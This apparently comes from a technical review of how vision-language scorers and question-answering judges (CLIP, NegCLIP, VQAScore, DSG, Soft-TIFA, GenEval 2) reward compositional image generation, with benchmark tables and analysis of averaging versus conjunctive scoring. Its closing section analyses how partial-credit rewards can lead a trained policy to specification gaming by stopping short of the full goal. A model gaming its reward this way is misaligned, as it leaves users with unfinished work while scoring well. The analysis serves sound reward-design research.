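A hard negative is a wrong match that closely resembles the right one. Ordinary batches contain few of them, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues added more. For each caption, they made a wrong version by swapping nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases. For each image, they added one of its three most similar images, with that image's captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO this way and called the result NegCLIP. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on ARO's relations, from 62% to 71% on its attributes, and from 46% to 86% on the COCO word-order task.

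Hsieh and colleagues checked whether models trained this way had learned to combine words or merely to spot artificial captions. They fine-tuned separate models on three kinds of wrong caption and tested each on captions made by the old rules and on SugarCrepe:

| Fine-tuning of CLIP | Swaps, old rules | Negation, old rules | Swaps, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hard negatives | 68.8% | 61.2% | 70.8% |
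| Replaced words | 90.0% | 85.1% | 74.9% |
| Swapped words | 94.5% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Added negations | 68.9% | 99.5% | 70.3% |
| People | 100% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Training on negations made the model almost perfect at rejecting negated captions but had no effect on swaps. Training on replaced words appears to substantially improve accuracy on swaps in the older tests, but most of that gain disappears on SugarCrepe, probably because the wrong captions in the older tests share the same awkward wording whatever the error. With naturally worded captions, training on swaps improves accuracy on swaps by about five points over ordinary fine-tuning.

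The gain is also small when the images change. On CompoSET, the group score was 4.4% for the original CLIP of the same size, 7.0% for NegCLIP and 5.5% for CLoVe, a later model trained on hard negatives. On Winoground, the scores were 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.8%. NegCLIP's training objective helps explain this. It compares each image with the altered captions but never compares an altered caption with different images, because the altered captions have no images of their own. The similar images it adds are other photographs, not versions of the same scene with two things swapped.

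Longer captions remain a problem too. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking a caption. In one, the model had to prefer the full caption to every version with one part replaced. In the other, it had to get all the same choices right using a separate short caption for each part. Most models did better with the short captions. CE-CLIP, another model trained on hard negatives, did better with the full ones, by 20 percentage points for captions made of objects and attributes. NegCLIP also did better with full captions of objects and attributes, by 3 points, but not with captions that included relations.

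Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that hard negatives can improve joint reasoning. It could also mean that training on altered full captions helps less with short ones. Accuracy still fell as captions grew. In captions with objects, attributes and relations, each extra relation lowered NegCLIP's accuracy at spotting a wrong relation by about 7 points, compared with 3 for an ordinary CLIP model. Gandhi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the gains from hard negatives overstated, because the tests don't measure whether a model still accepts a caption after a harmless rewording.

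### From choosing captions to rewarding images

ARO and SugarCrepe test whether a scorer can pick the right caption for an image, but policy training uses the scorer to compare images against a fixed text. A scorer could therefore pass both tests perfectly and still give the highest reward to the wrong scene, as with the tin and the bottle. Winoground's image score and CompoSET do compare images. CompoSET is closer to what a policy encounters because its images share most of their pixels, as do successive frames from a robot's camera.

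Even a good result on pairs of images is weak evidence that a scorer will work well in training. Suppose a scorer ranks the correct image above a wrongly joined one 90% of the time. If a policy can reach 20 different wrong images, and the errors are independent, the correct image beats all of them only 12% of the time. Real errors are correlated, so the true figure could be much higher, but training can go wrong if even one wrong image scores higher than the correct one. The policy can also produce images unlike any in the test.

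A designer could make use of the weak signal that the matching score reveals by rewarding the difference between two captions:

reward = score with the instruction − score with its swapped version

For the tin and the bottle, this gives 0.30 − 0.29 = 0.01 for the correct image and 0.33 − 0.34 = −0.01 for the wrong one. Any advantage an image has under both captions cancels out. The difference ranks the two images correctly exactly when the example passes the matching score, which for the small SigLIP model was 67% of the time on Winoground and 88% on ColorSwap. An empty table might also give a difference near 0, so the reward would still need a separate check that the objects are there. Each way of joining the parts wrongly would need its own contrasting caption, and the tests don't show whether such a small signal would still work if a policy were trained to exploit it.

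If a reward model gives "the cube is left of the sphere" the same score whichever side the cube is on, the policy will tend to settle on the arrangement that is easier to reach from its starting position. When the cube happens to start on the left, the policy may get the arrangement right, and the designer may never notice the fault.

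## Tests of how much one error lowers the score

Suppose an instruction has five parts, and an image either achieves or misses each one. If the score is an average of the parts, each error lowers it by 0.2. If the score is a conjunction computed with any t-norm, the first error lowers it from 1 to 0 and further errors don't change it. Experiments that add errors one at a time can therefore help distinguish an average from a conjunction.

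### Adding a false detail to a true caption

Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a red car. "A dog" is a true caption. "A dog and a blue car" adds a false detail, making it what *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) calls a half-truth. The false detail should lower the score whether a t-norm or an average combines the parts.

To build their test, Kargi and colleagues had a language model split photograph captions into objects and relations, then alter one of them slightly. A false object has the wrong noun or attribute. A false relation has the wrong relation word ("a dog under a red car") or reversed roles. Two other models screened the results, and the researchers checked the remaining examples by hand against the images, which left 1,437 comparisons. A scorer passes a comparison if the short true caption scores higher than the half-truth. These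 are the results for the main set of 509, based on COCO photographs:

| Model | All half-truths | False object | False relation | True and false additions both ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% | 32.2% |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3% | 70.9% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 58.2% |

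CLIP did about as badly on the other two sets, with 28.6% and 36.1%.

Kargi and colleagues compare this to the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People often judge a detailed, plausible description more probable than a shorter version of it, although adding detail can't make a description more probable. The parallel is loose, because CLIP's cosine similarity isn't a probability and the added detail here is known to be false.

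Adding text vectors can produce the same effect. Let s_A and s_B be the image's cosines with "a dog" and "a blue car", and c the cosine between the two phrases. If the caption's vector is the sum of the two phrase vectors, its score is

(s_A + s_B) / √(2 + 2c)

With invented values of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.5, the half-truth scores 0.26, which is more than "a dog" alone. The false detail would have to score below about 0.18 to lower the total, and a slightly altered version of something in the picture is unlikely to score that low. The false relations name two objects that are both in the picture, so a scorer that ignores the relation will score them as fuller descriptions of the image.

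The 34.0% figure describes a hard case. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that CLIP was right on 89.9% of the SugarCrepe examples that add a false object or attribute to a full caption. One likely reason for the difference is that a full caption already covers most of the picture, so an addition contributes less.

Text length could also affect the results. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) reports that CLIP's scores for six-word captions with the wrong image overlapped heavily with its scores for three-word captions with the right one. A scorer could also pass the half-truth test by favouring short captions. Kargi and colleagues therefore counted how often a true addition raised the score and the matching false one lowered it, and the last column of the table gives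 the results. CLIP does this barely more often than a random ordering would. FSC-CLIP, another fine-tuned version of CLIP, passes 61.3% of the half-truths, but in most of those cases the true addition doesn't raise its score either.

Kargi and colleagues propose a repair called CS-CLIP. Alongside the usual training on full captions, they fine-tuned CLIP to score a true phrase such as "brown horse" above an altered one such as "white horse". The altered phrases matter most, since training on true phrases without the altered ones reached only 47.7%. The repair lowered CLIP's average image classification accuracy from 63.6% to 59.9%.

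Like ARO and SugarCrepe, the half-truth test varies the text but not the image, which limits its value as evidence about rewards. On seven test sets that offer a choice of images, CS-CLIP picked the right image for a caption 39.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.6% for CLIP. Those sets test swaps and other small changes, not half-truths, but the results suggest that little of the improvement would benefit a policy. Kargi and colleagues leave the reverse test, in which the image contains the false addition, to future work.

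### Images with a known number of errors

Castro and colleagues kept the text fixed. Each caption in their data names a subject, a verb and an object, and has one matching image and one with a single element wrong. CLIP scored the matching image higher 88.8% of the time when the object was wrong, 86.9% when the subject was wrong and 81.5% when the verb was wrong. But across the dataset, the scores of matching and faulty images overlapped heavily, so a fixed pass mark would let many faulty images through.

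*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several errors. Its test, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts, each with between 4 and 76 images grouped by their errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group lacks the fruit, another has a blue shirt, and a third has both errors. The test compares groups only along chains in which each step adds an error. It never compares the first two groups with each other, because people may disagree about which single error is worse.

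The test has two main measures. Ordering is the rank correlation between the scores and the error counts along a chain, with 100 as the ideal. Separation compares neighbouring groups in a chain by finding the cut-off that best divides their scores. It is 100 if the two groups' scores don't overlap.

Saxon and colleagues compared CLIPScore, which is based on the plain CLIP cosine, with scorers that ask a vision-language model questions about the image, including TIFA and DSG. DSG gives no credit for an attribute if the object itself is missing.

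| Scorer | Ordering, all images | Ordering, naturally occurring errors | Separation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |

The best question-based scorer beat CLIPScore by eight points but used roughly a million times as much computation. On errors that image generators had made by themselves, the advantage shrank to under four points, and only 4 of the 14 question-based versions beat CLIPScore.

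Ordering penalises continuous scores, as Saxon and colleagues point out. If four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation, but scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 give only about 0.95. Separation favours continuous scores. It ignores direction, so two single images with different scores count as fully separated even if the faulty one scores higher. With three images in each group, random continuous scores would average about 57 on separation. CLIPScore's lead on separation is therefore weaker evidence than its ordering score.

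These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4V was the strongest judge in the comparison and there appears to be no published rerun with judges from 2025 or 2026. Even at the time, CLIPScore didn't do well on every task. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports that CLIP usually failed to rank image generators as human raters did, while two question-based scorers did well. *TIT-Score* (2025) found that on long prompts neither CLIPScore nor PickScore was reliably better than chance.

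T2IScoreScore also can't show whether a scorer averages. For three images with 0, 1 and 2 errors, a perfect conjunction gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, which have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the error counts. That is higher than any real scorer achieved on average. Saxon and colleagues measured the size of the drop in score, which averages about 0.9 standard deviations per added error for CLIPScore and 1.1 for DSG with GPT-4V. But they pooled first errors with later ones, and averaging and conjunction differ in how much the first error lowers the score compared with later ones.

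### Scorers trained on human preferences

Newer evidence comes from Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*. They had GPT-5 write prompts with several spatial relations, then make altered versions with one, two or three of the relations changed. The same image generator drew both versions, which keeps differences in visual quality small, and people checked the images. The scorer has to give the correct image a higher score than the faulty one for the original prompt. The test has 365 pairs, about half of them with a single error:

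| Scorer | One relation wrong | Two or three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 51.3% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 43.3% | 49.1% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% |
| VQAScore | 56.7% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 97.8% |

The first four were trained on human preferences. VQAScore, from Lin and colleagues, is the probability of a "Yes" answer, and SpatialScore is a model that Tang and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs of this kind. One wrong relation among several does not reliably change the score from the three older preference scorers. With about 180 pairs, results in the mid-forties are hard to distinguish from 50%. HPSv3 lowers the score for the error, but in four cases out of ten the reduction is too small to outweigh the other differences between two similar images.

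The two columns also give a rough estimate of the slope. If the score gap between the correct and the faulty image is normally distributed across pairs, the average gap in standard deviations can be calculated from the accuracy. For HPSv3, the gap is 0.27 standard deviations with one error and 0.52 with two or three, so it grows by a factor of 1.9. The factor would be between 2 and 3 if the score were an average, and 1 if it were a conjunction. It is 2.1 for VQAScore, but only 1.4 for GPT-5 and 1.3 for SpatialScore.

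By this estimate, HPSv3 and VQAScore behave more like an average, while the more accurate judges apply most of the penalty at the first error. SpatialScore's training makes this plausible, since it only compared correct images with faulty ones and never required ranking an image with one error above an image with two. But with so few pairs, HPSv3's true factor could be anywhere from about 1 to well over 3. A few mislabelled pairs would also lower the measured accuracy of the best judges and make their factors look too small.

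Some of these scorers seem to detect errors in style more easily than errors in position. *Position* (2025) used prompts that ask for an unattractive style and compared the scores of an image in that style and a conventionally attractive one. PickScore gave the image that followed the prompt the higher score 85% of the time, ImageReward 76% and HPSv2.1 57%. The more attractive image therefore doesn't always score higher, at least when the requested style affects the whole picture.

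Even when a scorer ranks two images correctly, their scores may be very close. In *SVGFaith* (2026), a test of scorers for generated vector graphics, PickScore's scores differed by no more than 0.01 in 68.1% of the image-based diagnostic pairs, and by no more than 0.05 in all of them. Small gaps don't affect a ranking, but they can have almost no effect on the total when a designer adds the score to another reward with a wider range.

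### When the faulty image looks better

Su and colleagues split a reward for image x and prompt c into two parts:

r(x, c) = q(x) + m(x, c)

Here q(x) is the image's average reward over all prompts, which includes its general visual appeal, and m(x, c) is the part of the reward that depends on how well the image matches the prompt c. A faulty image scores higher than a correct one when its advantage in q is larger than the error's penalty in m. If that penalty is close to zero, as it seems to be for PickScore on spatial relations, even a slight advantage in appearance determines which image scores higher.

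Tests that keep the image fixed can't detect this, but they do show how well a scorer recognises errors when appearance plays no part. Su and colleagues ran several preference scorers on SugarCrepe this way:

| Scorer | Detail added | Detail replaced | Details swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.9% | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| PickScore | 81.6% | 80.6% | 64.9% |
| ImageReward | 96.1% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
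| HPSv3 | 79.9% | 78.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.3% | 95.4% | 95.7% |

The last row is HPSv3's base vision-language model, before any preference training. Its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image matched the text indicated errors much better than HPSv3's score did. Preference training raised accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6% to 66.8% but lowered accuracy on swapped details by more than 23 points.

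Su and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style and flaws as well as in correctness, so a model can predict many choices between them from appearance alone. The choices themselves also reflect both appearance and correctness. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, scored 11 image generators on about 30 yes/no questions per prompt and compared the results with a public leaderboard based on users' votes. One generator, recraft-v4, was 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on the questions. They call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness, though the two rankings have a moderate correlation of 0.64 across the 11 generators.

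None of these experiments varies visual quality and the number of errors independently, so they don't show how much extra quality would make up for one missing object. Su and colleagues show that the penalty for errors can grow without making a scorer worse at predicting preferences. They trained a small vision-language model on 120,000 ordinary preference pairs, with and without 37,000 extra pairs that match one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt. Both versions predicted 66.3% of human choices. On the part of *MJ-Bench* (2024) where people marked which of two generated images better fits a prompt, the extra pairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% overall, and from 67.1% to 75.0% for spatial relations.

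## Judges that answer questions about the image

A judge that answers questions can score each part of an instruction separately. The designer then chooses how to combine the scores, instead of relying on a rule a model learned in training. Published methods differ in whether they split the instruction and in how they use the answers.

### From one question to a checklist

VQAScore, the yes/no judge from Lin and colleagues, asks one question about the whole instruction. Taken literally, the right answer is "no" if any part is missing, but a single error may not lower the probability of "yes" enough to reflect that. On the spatial-relation pairs from Tang and colleagues, the probability seemed to fall more as an average over the parts would.

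*TIFA* uses a language model to list the elements of the prompt and write two questions about each. For "three" in "three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and a multiple-choice question about how many dogs there are. Another language model answers every question from the prompt alone, and *TIFA* discards the questions on which the two models disagree. The judge then answers the remaining questions about the image, and the score is the share it gets right.

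The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), from Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), also records which questions depend on others. "Is the motorcycle blue?" makes sense only if there is a motorcycle. If the judge answers "no" to the question about the object, DSG counts every dependent question as "no" too. It does this because judges can contradict themselves. For one image, a judge answered "no" to "is there a car?" and "yes" to "is the car playing soccer?". The final score is the average of all the answers.

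For the image of the lone red cube, the judge answers one question for each of the five parts of "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere". A careless judge might answer that the sphere is missing but still answer "yes" to the questions about its colour and position. A plain average would then give the image 0.8, while DSG would give it 0.4. With a careful judge, which answers "no" to all three questions, both methods give 0.4. DSG therefore removes the credit that comes from contradictory answers, but it still gives partial credit for the parts that are correct, so the image with the positions swapped still earns 0.8.

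Cho and colleagues tested the dependency rule with PaLI, a vision-language model from Google. The rule raised the share of answers that matched people's from 65.2% to 73.8%. The correlation between the total score and people's overall ratings barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.571.

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks images with an object detector and CLIP instead of asking questions. The detector finds the objects, and a program counts them and compares the positions of their centres. The program then cuts out each object and places it on a grey background, and CLIP classifies its colour. An image is correct only if every check succeeds, so GenEval gives no partial credit. Its score is a logical conjunction, and because each check returns 0 or 1, every t-norm would give the same score.

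### GenEval's drift from human judgement

When GenEval was published, its verdicts matched human annotators' on 83% of images, while two annotators matched each other on 88%. On images where all annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison on eight generators released over about three years, with more than 23,000 annotations. These are the percentages of images that GenEval and people marked correct for five of the generators:

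| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was about right for the oldest generators and far too strict for the newest. It also put Qwen-Image six points ahead of Gemini, though people saw almost no difference between them. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and images from newer generators look less like those photographs. In one case it labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird. The rule for positions is also crude. A suitcase under a table may fail the check because it overlaps with the table.

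Under an all-or-nothing rule, one such mistake is enough to reject the whole image. Suppose each check is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent. A perfect image then passes three checks 86% of the time, but ten checks only 60% of the time. An all-or-nothing rule therefore needs a more accurate judge than averaging does, and the required accuracy rises with the length of the instruction.

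### GenEval 2: people label every part

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval with a harder test, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 parts. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five parts: the number, the colour, the pigs, the action and the sheep. The prompts are templates filled at random from 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. This produces unusual scenes that a generator can't copy from familiar photographs, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

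People labelled images for half of the prompts, ticking off each part on a checklist. Each image was given to only one annotator, because three annotators had agreed completely on 91% of the 200 images in a pilot. A prompt counts as correct only if every part is correct.

The best system at the time, Qwen-Image using prompts that a language model had rewritten in more detail, got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. Most of this gap arises because a whole prompt is right only if all its parts are. If each part had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts with 3 to 10 parts would be completely correct.

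Without rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did slightly better than Qwen-Image, with 84.4% of parts and 31.0% of prompts correct. It completed 58% of prompts with three parts, 42% with five, 18% with seven and 4% with ten. It got 99% of the objects and 91% of the attributes right, but only about 70% of the counts and positions. Most of its incomplete images therefore contain the right things in the wrong number or arrangement. Averaging over the parts gives these images high scores.

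### Soft-TIFA and its two means

Soft-TIFA is the scoring method that Kamath and colleagues built for GenEval 2. The templates that produce the prompts also produce the questions, one for each part of the prompt. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, answers them from the image, and Soft-TIFA uses the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates how many parts are correct, and the geometric mean is supposed to indicate whether all of them are.

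Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. They ran each method with four different judge models:

| Judge model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
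| Qwen3-VL | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

The geometric mean does best with all three Qwen models, and VQAScore does best with GPT-4o, so whether splitting the prompt helps depends on the model that answers. The geometric mean beats the arithmetic mean with every model, as expected when the human label is a conjunction.

These figures make all the methods look better at judging images than they are. AUROC compares images across prompts, and images for short prompts are correct much more often. Given Gemini's success rates at each prompt length, a score based only on the number of parts in the prompt would reach an AUROC of about 75%. In policy training, the instruction stays fixed while the images vary, so such a score would be useless.

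Soft-TIFA was also less affected by changes in generators. With each Qwen model as the judge, VQAScore agreed well with people on images from generators older than the judge, but less well on images from newer ones. Agreement declined less for Soft-TIFA's geometric mean. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a question about one part is less sensitive to changes in the overall look of images. Another possible reason is that newer generators make fewer errors per image, so their faulty images are harder to tell from correct ones when the judge scores the whole prompt at once. The result is relevant to training, where images also change as the policy improves. But it comes from three judges in one model family, and Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA could drift too over a longer period.

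### What the geometric mean pays for an incomplete image

If a judge gives nine parts of an image a score of 1 and the tenth a score of 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.74. The mean also depends on how many parts the prompt has. If the judge is almost certain that one part is missing and gives it 0.01, while all the others get 1, the geometric mean is 0.22 for a three-part prompt and 0.63 for a ten-part one, so one pass mark can't suit both.

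This generosity shows up in the results for whole generators:

| Generator, without rewriting | Parts correct, people | Arithmetic mean | Prompts correct, people | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

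For Gemini, the arithmetic mean is slightly below the share of parts that people marked correct, so the judge isn't too lenient on the parts overall. But the geometric mean is 44.6, well above the 31.0% of prompts that people marked correct. Even if every complete image scored the full 1, the incomplete ones must have averaged about 0.2 to produce that mean. Some of that 0.2 comes from the judge's mistakes about particular images, and the rest is partial credit. The geometric mean is therefore a poor estimate of how many images are complete, although it is a good way to rank them.

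### Would the minimum or the product do better?

Kamath and colleagues compared only the two means, but *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) uses the product. For "a green bench and a red car", it asks a judge about "a green bench" and "a red car" separately and multiplies the two probabilities of "yes". Each question keeps a colour together with its object, so swapping the colours in the image lowers both probabilities.

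The product and the geometric mean rank images for one prompt identically, so their AUROC on GenEval 2 could differ only through comparisons between prompts of different lengths. The product would probably have the higher AUROC, because it gives lower scores to images for long prompts, which generators rarely satisfy in full. It still wouldn't be any better at choosing between two images for the same prompt.

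The size of the reward would change much more. If the judge's probabilities are accurate and its errors independent, the average product equals the expected share of complete images, which people measured at 31.0%. The geometric mean is never lower than the product, so it tends to overestimate that share. The product tends to underestimate it when the judge is slightly unsure of every part, as in the ten-part case.

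The minimum doesn't penalise long prompts in this way, but it depends entirely on the judge's lowest answer, so one mistaken "no" rejects a correct image. Strict rules may therefore work better with GenEval 2's clear, templated questions than with natural prompts, as they did in Alshehri and colleagues' tests with CLIP.

Some designers instead take an average and cap it. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) scores an image on up to six aspects, including its subjects, attributes and layout, and takes a weighted average. It caps the total at 0.35 if subjects and their number score 0.3 or less, at 0.55 if attributes do, and at 0.65 if layout and relations do. Suppose the prompt asks for no written text and the image is perfect except for its layout, which scores 0 because, for example, the objects' positions are swapped. The weighted average is 0.85, and the cap lowers the reward to 0.65 out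 of 1.

### How splitting a prompt goes wrong

When a language model writes the questions for a free-form prompt, it may leave something out. If no question covers "to the left of", the image with the positions swapped gets full marks under every aggregator. GenEval 2 avoids this problem, which affects any method for free-form prompts.

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, measured how much the questions matter. They started from a version of TIFA whose scores correlated at 0.32 with people's ratings on a five-point scale. Marking every important word in the prompt and requiring a question about each raised the correlation to 0.34. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its top answer raised it to 0.42, and removing questions about things the prompt never mentioned raised it to 0.51. Invented questions did more harm than missing ones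 in this test. The balance could be different for a relational goal, because a missing question about the relation removes the only check that matters. That loss would hardly change an overall correlation across many kinds of prompt.

Duplicate questions are a less obvious problem. Cho and colleagues checked the questions for 30 prompts by hand and found that only 65.4% of TIFA's were unique, compared with 97.5% of DSG's. When a question about one part of the prompt is duplicated, averaging the scores counts that part twice and multiplying them squares its score, but the minimum stays the same.

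DSG's dependency rule prevents contradictions, but it also spreads a mistake about an object to every question that depends on that object. If the judge overlooks the cube in a perfect image of the cube and sphere, DSG also marks the cube's colour and position as wrong, and the score falls from 1 to 0.4. Other errors come from a general tendency to answer "yes". Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of DSG's Winoground questions whose right answer was "no".

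Rewording the questions can help keep a judge from simply agreeing. *VISTAR* (2025) asks each question together with its opposite and gives credit only if the judge answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. To check a prompt for three dogs, *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) asks how many dogs there are, which the judge can't answer with "yes". *FineGRAIN* also tested whether judges could spot 27 kinds of failure in generated images, and concluded that current metrics miss many such errors.

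Some parts are also harder to judge than others. In 2023, PaLI matched people's answers on 83% of questions about objects, 78% about positions, 70% about actions and 67% about counts. On prompts about counting, it marked far too many answers correct, about 72% for one generator where people marked 47%. The newer Qwen3-VL scored verbs too low. For the four best generators on GenEval 2, its average score for "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over" was 31.4, while people marked 65.0% of them correct. Its averages for counts and positions followed the human pattern more closely, although an average can be right when many individual answers are wrong.

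One wrongly low answer about a verb lowers an arithmetic mean over ten parts by at most 0.1, but under a strict rule it can bring the whole score close to zero. A strict reward for relational goals therefore depends most on the kinds of questions that judges have answered least accurately.

### The case for a single question

Asking one question about the whole prompt avoids the omissions, duplicates and dependency errors that can occur when a prompt is split into a list of questions. It also preserves the relations between parts of the prompt. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which loses the contrast between the two people.

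Lin and colleagues compared the approaches on Winoground, using the same judge model for every method in each comparison. With their own model, VQAScore had a group score of 46.0%, while TIFA (16.0%) and DSG (9.8%) scored below chance. With two other models, VQAScore scored 28.5% and 29.8%, and the methods that split the prompt were again below chance.

Part of that gap probably comes from ties. TIFA and DSG average a handful of right-or-wrong answers, so two images often get exactly the same score, and Winoground counts a tie as a failure. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, repeated the comparison with a much stronger judge, Qwen3.5-27B, and included Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean, which rarely produces ties. The table gives group scores on Winoground, rank correlations with people's ratings on two sets of generated images, and accuracy on NegBench's questions about negation,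 where guessing gives 25%:

| Method | Winoground | GenAI-Bench ratings | TIFA160 ratings | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 44.5% | 0.549 | 0.673 | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | 64.8% | 0.546 | 0.762 | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 75.5% | 0.698 | 0.737 | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 74.5% | 0.720 | 0.780 | 86.9% |

VQAScore still leads on Winoground, but by much less. VQAScore does better on one set of human ratings, and Soft-TIFA does better on the other. The comparison doesn't include the geometric mean, and Soft-TIFA is somewhat weaker here because its questions come from a language model rather than a template.

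The failure on negation has a simple cause. DSG and Soft-TIFA assume that the right answer to every question is "yes". Wiles and colleagues give the example of a bridge with no cars on it, where DSG asked whether there were cars. It gave all four generated images 0.25, although people rated them as near-perfect matches. Ramos and colleagues fix this by asking the judge each question twice, once with the image and once with only the prompt, and rewarding agreement:

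a = P(yes from image) · P(yes from prompt) + P(no from image) · P(no from prompt)

The question about cars now gets a high score when both answers are "no". This rule alone raised accuracy on negation from 19.1% to 88.3%.

VQAScore is also useful for choosing among candidate images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that picking the image with the highest VQAScore out of nine raised people's ratings more than picking with the other scorers tested. This result does not show how high VQAScore rates a nearly complete image, and because the score is a single probability, it does not identify which part is missing.

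Which method agrees best with people also depends on what researchers ask them. TIFA's annotators rated images from 1 to 5 according to how many elements were missing or wrong, so their ratings include partial credit, which favours scores that average. GenEval 2 counts a prompt as correct only if every part is, which favours stricter rules. Wiles and colleagues collected ratings in four formats and found that the ranking of image generators could change with the format. A high correlation with human ratings is therefore no evidence that a score requires every part of a goal to be met.

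DEPICT averages VQAScore with a weighted mean of the answers to the separate questions. This average clearly beat the best single method on the GenAI-Bench ratings, but its gain on TIFA160 was within the margin of error. Used as a reward, it would still give partial credit to incomplete images. If an image has nine of its ten parts, VQAScore's single question correctly gives it 0, and the separate questions are equally weighted and correctly answered, the image gets a reward of 0.45.

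## When partial credit makes stopping short pay

An image with nine of the ten requested parts can score anywhere from 0 to about 0.95, depending on the scorer. How much this matters in training depends on what the model must do to produce the tenth part.

The argument that partial credit leads to specification gaming has three premises:

- An unfinished job earns part of the reward.
- Finishing is costly, because the missing part is hard to achieve or because attempts at it endanger the parts already in place.
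- Training finds the policy with the highest expected reward.

If all three hold, and trying to finish is expected to lose more reward than the last part adds, the trained policy will stop short. Partial credit alone isn't enough, because an average still gives its highest score to the complete image, so a policy that could finish without risking or losing reward would do so.

### The last part as a gamble

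Suppose a policy has achieved k − 1 of k parts and can make one attempt at the last, with probability p of success. Under an average, stopping earns (k − 1)/k. If a failed attempt destroys everything, trying earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is p. Trying is better only if

p > (k − 1)/k

Trying to finish raises the policy's expected reward only if the chance of success, p, is above 50% for an instruction with two parts, 80% for five and 90% for ten, so longer instructions require safer attempts. A client who has no use for an unfinished job would want the policy to try whenever p is above 0, and rewarding only full success sets the threshold at 0.

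Most failures do less damage. Suppose an attempt at one more part of a k-part instruction succeeds with probability p, and a failure loses m of the parts already in place. The expected gain from trying is p/k and the expected loss is (1 − p)m/k, so trying is worthwhile if p > m/(m + 1), regardless of the instruction's length. If a failure loses one part, the threshold is one half. If it loses nothing, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

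For any scoring rule, the threshold is

p > (score now − score after failure) / (full score − score after failure)

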